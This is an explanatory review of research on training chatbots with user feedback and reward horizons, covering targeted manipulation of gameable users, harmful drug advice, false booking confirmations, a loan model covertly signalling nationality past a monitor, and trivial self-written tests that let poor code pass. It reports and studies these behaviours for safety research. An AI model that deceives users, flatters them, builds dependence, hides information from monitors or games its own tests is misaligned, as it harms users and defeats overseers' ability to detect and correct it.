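Williams and colleagues tested how much of a clue the chatbot needs to tell gameable users from others, using groups of equal size. When the clue was a favourite colour, it learned to give harmful advice to people whose profiles mentioned red things but not to those who preferred blue. When the only clue was a subtle difference in the opening message, it struggled to separate the groups in one-turn conversations but did so easily with two turns. When the openings were identical and only the user's later message could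 distinguish the groups, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

The 2% result comes only from the version with explicit profiles. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore softened their claim in the conference paper, from saying that training "will learn" to target such users to saying that it "can learn" to do so.

A one-turn reward limits which reactions count, but the model can still read earlier messages and stored memories. These remain part of *x* and may reveal which users are easily influenced. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will score its reply.

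### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried mixing in public safety data, which consists of examples of better and worse replies to risky requests. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce harmful advice in therapy talk. It did improve the chatbot's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where lower scores are better:

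| Version of the chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would have preferred the last version to the original model. The version trained with 2% gameable users also looks harmless, probably because nothing in the test questions suggests that the user is gameable. When a reader of the blog post raised this, one of the researchers guessed that scores would be much worse if the questions included a gameable user's profile.

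The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tested general instructions, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in one version they used the removed conversations as bad examples. The filter often reduced harm, but no version eliminated it.

In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter recognised most harmful replies. But among the replies that passed, mildly indulgent ones still scored better than firm ones, and the chatbot became more indulgent than any example in its training data. Eventually the filter was removing almost all the therapy conversations. In these two settings, blocking replies with the same filter before users saw them would probably have worked better than using it only to clean the training data.

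In booking help, the filter caught the false confirmations, and the chatbot stopped making them. Instead, it got better at talking people out of booking. When someone wanted a weekend pass for a film festival, the chatbot warned that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive, but it still let much of this discouragement through. Discouragement is harder to detect than a false confirmation, since a person who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking failed.

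In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. The feedback still rewards manipulation, so when one form is removed, another that the detector misses can replace it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions newer remedies, including rewards that specifically target deception. These rewards might also work poorly in the festival example, because a warning about subtitles can be true.

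The chatbot's written reasoning was also a poor safeguard. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Even when one profile included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, only one of 20 answers advised against taking the drug.

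### What happens when users' wishes are hidden?

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The reward was the user's simulated mood at the end of the conversation, so this was not a one-turn reward. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the kind of Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

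The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault, telling them they weren't in the wrong and naming no fault of theirs. The rate rose by 3 or 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users, depending on which language model judged the replies. With no validation-seekers, the rate stayed at 34% to 36%.

Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. Training with validation-seekers raised its endorsement of posters who were at fault by an average of 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't.

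The model hadn't lost its ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated this ability, *d*′, from the model's general reluctance to endorse people, *c*:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

Here *H* is the share of blameless posters the model endorsed, *F* is the share of posters at fault it endorsed, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The original model's shares of 61% and 34% give *d*′ ≈ 0.69 and *c* ≈ 0.07. Raising the proportion of validation-seekers from none to half lowered *c* by 0.46, meaning the model endorsed both groups more readily, while *d*′ rose slightly.

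When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it largely targeted particular people, as Williams and colleagues' model had. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. So a chatbot may flatter only the people who want flattery if it can identify them, and may otherwise become more flattering to everyone.

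In one variant, which comes close to a reward computed from users' messages, a language model rated each whole conversation. It wasn't given the user's secret wish or mood, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Adding validation-seekers still had about three quarters of its original effect. Zhang and colleagues think the users' messages revealed their wishes and so influenced the ratings. Methods that look for approval in users' next messages would pick up the same wishes.

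Standard sycophancy tests missed most of this change too. Penalties for endorsing people worked in some training runs but not others. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of six publicly released models trained for empathy also endorsed more of them than the original models did. The models differed from the originals in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether empathy training was the cause.

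### Do the objections undermine the result?

The most obvious objection is that none of the feedback came from real people. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models to collect real ratings would be expensive and possibly unethical. Liang and colleagues did test their simulation-trained shopping assistants on 200 people. Participants initially rated the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction 3.74 out of 5, and the one trained on feedback after a simulated outcome 3.69. Once they learned whether the products met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. The assistant trained on simulated customers' immediate satisfaction therefore misled real people too. However, the participants were shopping to requirements the researchers had given them, which is a very different situation from asking about heroin.

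Another fair objection is that the simulated users were told to like harmful replies. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of such users is enough, and this minority is plausible because Claude users approved of some potentially harmful conversations. But their answer assumes that the chatbot can identify these users, which the 2% experiment made easy.

*Moloch's Bargain* gives better evidence of what happens when feedback is less slanted. El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated readers with varied personas chose between two standalone messages. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were told to be truthful. Most rates stayed low. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% in one model's social media posts, but fell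 from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% in the other's. This suggests that rewarding single messages can encourage deception even when readers don't ask for it, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than in therapy conversations.

The effect of model size is harder to determine. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The later experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. A more capable model might resist harmful feedback better, but it might also be better at recognising vulnerable users. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that a large commercial model can become more flattering, but not that it targeted anyone.

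Finally, Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot no competing reward, whereas companies usually combine users' reactions with scores for helpfulness and safety. The safety data only partly made up for this, because it taught the chatbot how to answer other requests but didn't change the reward for encouraging a gullible user. A safety score for the encouraging reply could outweigh the user's approval if the safety model detected the harm, which it would probably do more reliably for advice to take heroin than for a remark about tiring subtitles.

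## Does stopping at one turn keep training safe?

Stopping at one turn removes one danger but leaves others. A one-turn reward gives a reply no direct credit for anything after the user's next message, so it doesn't favour a chatbot that accepts a worse reaction now to make the user dependent on it later. But flattery and false reassurance usually get a good reaction in the next message, so a one-turn reward still favours them. Developers also retrain their models on conversations that earlier versions shaped, so some of a reply's later effects can still influence training.

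### The case for a short horizon

AI safety researchers call training "myopic" when each action earns credit only for its immediate result. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, considers a program that imitates a person and has a discount factor of zero. Such a program never gains by imitating badly now to make imitation easier later. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* mentions "stop-gradients" as another name for the idea. In machine-learning software, a stop-gradient command makes the training update treat a quantity as fixed even though it depends on the model. A one-turn reward has a similar effect, because the update ignores how the reply changes the user's later messages.

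Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot about plans to see friends. The user's next message scores 0.3 if the chatbot sulks and 0.6 if it gives a friendly answer. But sulking leads the user to see less of the friends and write to the chatbot more, which adds 2 points of reward over the following weeks. A one-turn reward therefore favours the friendly answer, while a reward that counts all those weeks favours sulking.

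A short horizon also limits which kinds of influence a system can discover. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a kind of influence takes *N* steps, a system with a training horizon shorter than *N* can't carry it out during training.

### Short horizons with an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method. Each step earns

*r*(step) = *r*(immediate) + *r*(approval),

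where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Later rewards don't count towards the step. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

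With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost nothing. With MONA, the rewriting step received no reward based on the later decision. The decisions no longer depended on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without that information.

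In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. When trained with MONA, the model wrote programs that scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had held back. This is the best evidence for stopping early, because it shows that a short horizon can prevent cheating that nobody has detected.

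But the overseer's approval differs from a user's reaction, because Farquhar and colleagues require the overseer to judge a step without seeing what it led to. To test dropping this condition, they had a frozen model make the loan decision after each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding the nationality in its tone, because that signal affected the frozen model's decisions.

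A user's next message is more like the frozen model's decision than the overseer's approval, because it comes from someone the reply has just influenced. MONA's results therefore provide little evidence about one-turn rewards from users. They apply better to rewards from a rater who reads a reply and estimates its later effects, although the model still has an incentive to mislead that rater.

Farquhar and colleagues also state that MONA can't stop a chatbot from choosing individual replies that match a user's beliefs instead of the truth. They don't recommend it for current systems. MONA reduces performance because an overseer won't approve a good move whose value only becomes clear later, such as the AlphaGo move that top Go players first thought was a blunder. That loss seems worth accepting only once people can no longer catch most cheating by monitoring.

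### Harm that pays immediately

Stopping at one turn discourages only the harmful plans that lower the reward at the start. Sulking lowers it, but a chatbot can also build dependence by being warm and attentive, which earns a good reaction straight away, as the relationship-seeking versions did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A one-turn reward would favour such versions even though it gives no credit for the attachment that followed. Williams and colleagues' chatbot likewise learned to encourage drug use in conversations that ended after one reply.

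A short horizon also misses delayed harms, as with the clickbait in Carroll and colleagues' example. The timing of the user's judgement also matters. A one-step horizon protects Bob, the user in their conspiracy example, if he judges the first theory by his original preferences. But if he scores the theory after it has converted him, the score rises from −100 to 100, so converting him is rewarded within a single step. A user's next message always comes after the reply has had its effect. One reply rarely converts anyone, but it can easily persuade a user that a bad plan is sensible, and any thanks in the next message then reflect the user's changed view.

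Carroll and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can decide whose judgement should count. They describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health, she ends up satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. They compare eight objectives, including a myopic one and one that judges everything by the person's initial preferences. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to having no AI. Every objective either permits some undesirable influence or risks ruling out almost everything useful.

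Another difficulty, raised in Richard Ngo's arguments against myopic training, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, is that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted model. A chatbot may have learned longer-term aims from other training, or from the character its developers gave it, and a one-turn reward may not remove them. This matters because companies rarely train on user reactions alone. Composer, for example, also goes through reinforcement learning on long coding tasks.

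Ngo also argued that if an overseer watches a whole sequence of actions before approving each one, the incentive for multi-step manipulation returns. The overseer would then approve the early steps that set up the manipulation along with the last one. A developer who labels every reply by how well the conversation ended would create the same incentive.

### How retraining brings later effects back

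Even when each round of training uses a one-turn reward, the next round starts with the users and conversations that the last one left. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users mainly want agreement, and the chatbot is rather agreeable. Between rounds, 90% of those users stay, compared with 70% of the others. If nobody new joins, the share who want agreement rises to about 76% after ten rounds. The one-turn reward will then mostly reflect their reactions, although no reply was ever rewarded for driving the others away.

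Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of feedback in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's data that its own behaviour causes, such as a change in who uses the system or what those people respond to. The researchers asked when a system that should ignore such changes starts to exploit them.

They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

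| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A program with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect, even though cooperating every time would earn more in the long run. In this test, defection is the desired result because it shows that the program maximizes only its immediate reward.

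Ordinary learning programs almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many of them in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many now learned to cooperate, especially with a large group and frequent replacements. The training inside each program still ignored the future, but programs that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the best were chosen for copying.

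Even without this selection, cooperation persisted in three of five runs of Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action. The programs mostly repeated their previous move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection usually followed defection and earned −0.5. Q-learning averaged these rewards, so its estimate for cooperation included the benefits of earlier cooperation.

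A reward model trained on chat logs could make the same mistake. Suppose a clingy reply always lowers the next message's score by 0.1, but users who have become attached to the chatbot give scores 0.3 higher whatever it writes:

| | Ordinary reply | Clingy reply |
|---|---|---|
| User not attached | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Attached user | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If 90% of clingy replies go to attached users but only 10% of ordinary replies do, clingy replies earn an average reward of 0.67 and ordinary ones 0.53. A reward model without information about who is attached will then score clingy replies higher, even though both groups react worse to them. Nie and colleagues noticed a similar bias within conversations at Meta, where a user's enjoyment of earlier messages raised the predicted score of the latest one.

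Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which people became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Selecting the best recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users sooner. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable to exploit its influence on users.

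They tried to prevent this by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from its own changes. Rotation nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game but didn't work well for the news service. A chatbot company could try something similar by comparing new versions only on users who had used neither. But those users would still have habits from earlier versions, and the test would miss effects that take weeks to appear.

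Companies also select among models. Meta judged new versions of its characters by how much users engaged with them over a week, and Chai has deployed more than 100 models a week. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers who adjust training settings and keep whichever work best are running a weak selection loop. If they choose by how often users return, they can favour a model that builds dependence even though every reward in its training covers only one turn. Krueger and colleagues' programs were tiny, and their news simulation assumed that people's interests would shift, so the experiments can't show how strong this effect is in a chatbot.

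Memory can carry effects forward without retraining. Suppose a user responds warmly to reassurance, and the software saves a note that this person likes encouragement. The note becomes part of *x* in later conversations, so one reaction can influence advice the user gets months later. Hao and colleagues' user profiles worked in a similar way. If developers also use later reactions to train the software that writes the notes, that training rewards effects across conversations, even if every reply has a one-turn reward.

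A one-turn reward gives no credit for effects that appear after the user's next message, but a reply can still have such effects. Someone who remembers that the chatbot took their side in one quarrel may bring it the next one, expecting support.

### Blocking the path through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose keeping the horizon unchanged and removing the reward for one kind of effect. Their path-specific objectives protect "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to specify what these parts should be like, and easy to do damage by deliberately manipulating them.

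One example of a path-specific objective involves a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10. Someone is blocking the short route, and the robot can use it only after pushing the person into the river. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route.

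For a chatbot, the objective would be

*J*(path) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*, *m*), with *Z* as it would be after *ȳ*],

where *Z* is the delicate part of the user's state of mind and *ȳ* is a default reply, such as a plain and neutral answer. The path to block runs from the reply through *Z* to the next message and its score.

If *Z* covers the user's whole state of mind, the message in the calculation is whatever the user would have written after the default reply. A reward based only on that message gives every reply the same score, so the chatbot learns nothing. Developers would have to block only some mental changes, perhaps attachment and pride, and let the user's understanding count, so that "Chicken stock isn't vegetarian" would still lower the recipe's score.

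Even blocking only the user's feelings removes evidence about the reply's quality, along with the reward for exploiting those feelings. Relief can show that a solution worked, and irritation often means that a reply missed the point. Leaving beliefs unblocked is risky too, because a false booking confirmation earns its reward by changing what the user believes.

Developers would also have to estimate how the user would have felt after a reply that nobody sent. A clear explanation can affect the next message directly, which is permitted, and by improving the user's mood, which is the blocked path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that when the paths split in this way, experiments can't isolate the permitted effect without further assumptions. They suggest approximations, such as predicting the delicate state (here, the user's mood) under a trusted default policy or keeping it fixed at its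 starting value.

They tested these approximations in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Users' preferences drifted more slowly, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. The drift didn't stop, because even random recommendations changed users' preferences in this simulation. Removing the incentive to influence users is enough only when accidental influence is unlikely to hurt them.

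The robot also takes the short route if the person falls into the river by accident. Similarly, a chatbot with a path-specific objective might have no incentive to make users dependent but still benefit from users who are already dependent.

### What longer horizons achieved

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that one-turn rewards make chatbots too passive, because they favour a finished-looking answer over a question that would lead to a better one. Their reward simulates how the conversation might continue after each reply and scores the result:

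*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

Task success measures how well the final result matches a reference answer or passes a test. The middle term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. A reward for immediate helpfulness gave a complete but wrong program a higher score than a reply that first asked what the user needed. Scoring the conversation two or three turns later put the clarifying reply much higher, because the code that followed it was correct. In tests on document writing, looking ahead also worked better than scoring the same qualities straight after the reply.

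Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Those who used the new model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished in 10.4% less time than those who used the original Llama model. In a separate test, the new model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also did so unnecessarily on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

These results show that a longer horizon can make conversations shorter and more useful. But the reward penalised length and measured task success against a fixed standard, two protections that a reward for continued conversation lacks. Because the standard was fixed, persuading users to want something else could not raise the task-success score. None of the tests measured deception or dependence. Rewarding only engagement could produce very different behaviour over the same number of turns.

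Liang and colleagues extended the horizon in another way when training shopping assistants. The reward still came from one judgement per interaction, but made after a simulated purchase. The language model that simulated the outcome didn't need to see the sales conversation, so a misleading reply couldn't make the product look better than it was.

In their test with 200 people, Liang and colleagues scored a purchase −1 if it didn't meet the buyer's requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement cheaply. Not buying scored 0. The assistant trained on immediate satisfaction averaged −0.16, worse than if its customers had bought nothing, while the one trained with hindsight averaged 0.43. Hindsight training also raised the model's score on a test of invented facts, where higher is better, from 0.44 to 0.50. It slightly lowered the rate of sycophancy on another test, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

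Farquhar and colleagues object that judging actions by their outcomes can bring back multi-step cheating, as it did with the loan applications. This is compatible with the shopping result. The assistant's claims could not change whether a television was 4K or 8K, so the shopping outcome was a good check on them. In the loan experiment, the outcome was another model's decision, which the rewritten application could influence.

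Hindsight is therefore most promising when facts can later confirm or refute the advice, such as whether a booking exists or a program runs. It offers less protection when the outcome is how the user feels about a decision. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging a whole sequence by someone's final preferences leaves a system free to change those preferences. Liang and colleagues' shoppers had fixed requirements, so the study couldn't test this risk.

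### What each kind of reward can favour

The table compares outside ratings, rewards based on one user reaction, and rewards based on all the user's reactions in a conversation. It assumes that the scoring rule favours warm or continued responses and that developers add no separate safeguards.

| Behaviour | Outside rating | One-turn reaction | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome but useful advice | Rewarded if the rater sees its value | Seldom rewarded | Rewarded if the user reports the benefit before the conversation ends |
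| A question that leads to a better answer | Rewarded if the rater expects it to help | Rewarded if the user answers willingly | Rewarded for the better answer too |
| Flattery | Rewarded only if it appeals to the rater | Rewarded | Rewarded unless it backfires in time |
| A falsehood the user can't detect | Rewarded if the rater misses it too | Rewarded | Rewarded unless the user finds out in time |
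| Holding something back so the user asks for it | Seldom rewarded | Rewarded if any answer counts | Rewarded again each time it prolongs the conversation |
| Warmth that makes the user dependent | The warmth may be rewarded | The warmth is rewarded | Both the warmth and the later dependence are rewarded |
| Accepting a bad reaction now to build dependence | Not rewarded | No direct reward, though selection between versions can favour it | Rewarded if the gain comes before the conversation ends |
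| Adapting to a user's particular weaknesses | Little reward, since the rater is someone else | Rewarded | Rewarded, with more time to find them |
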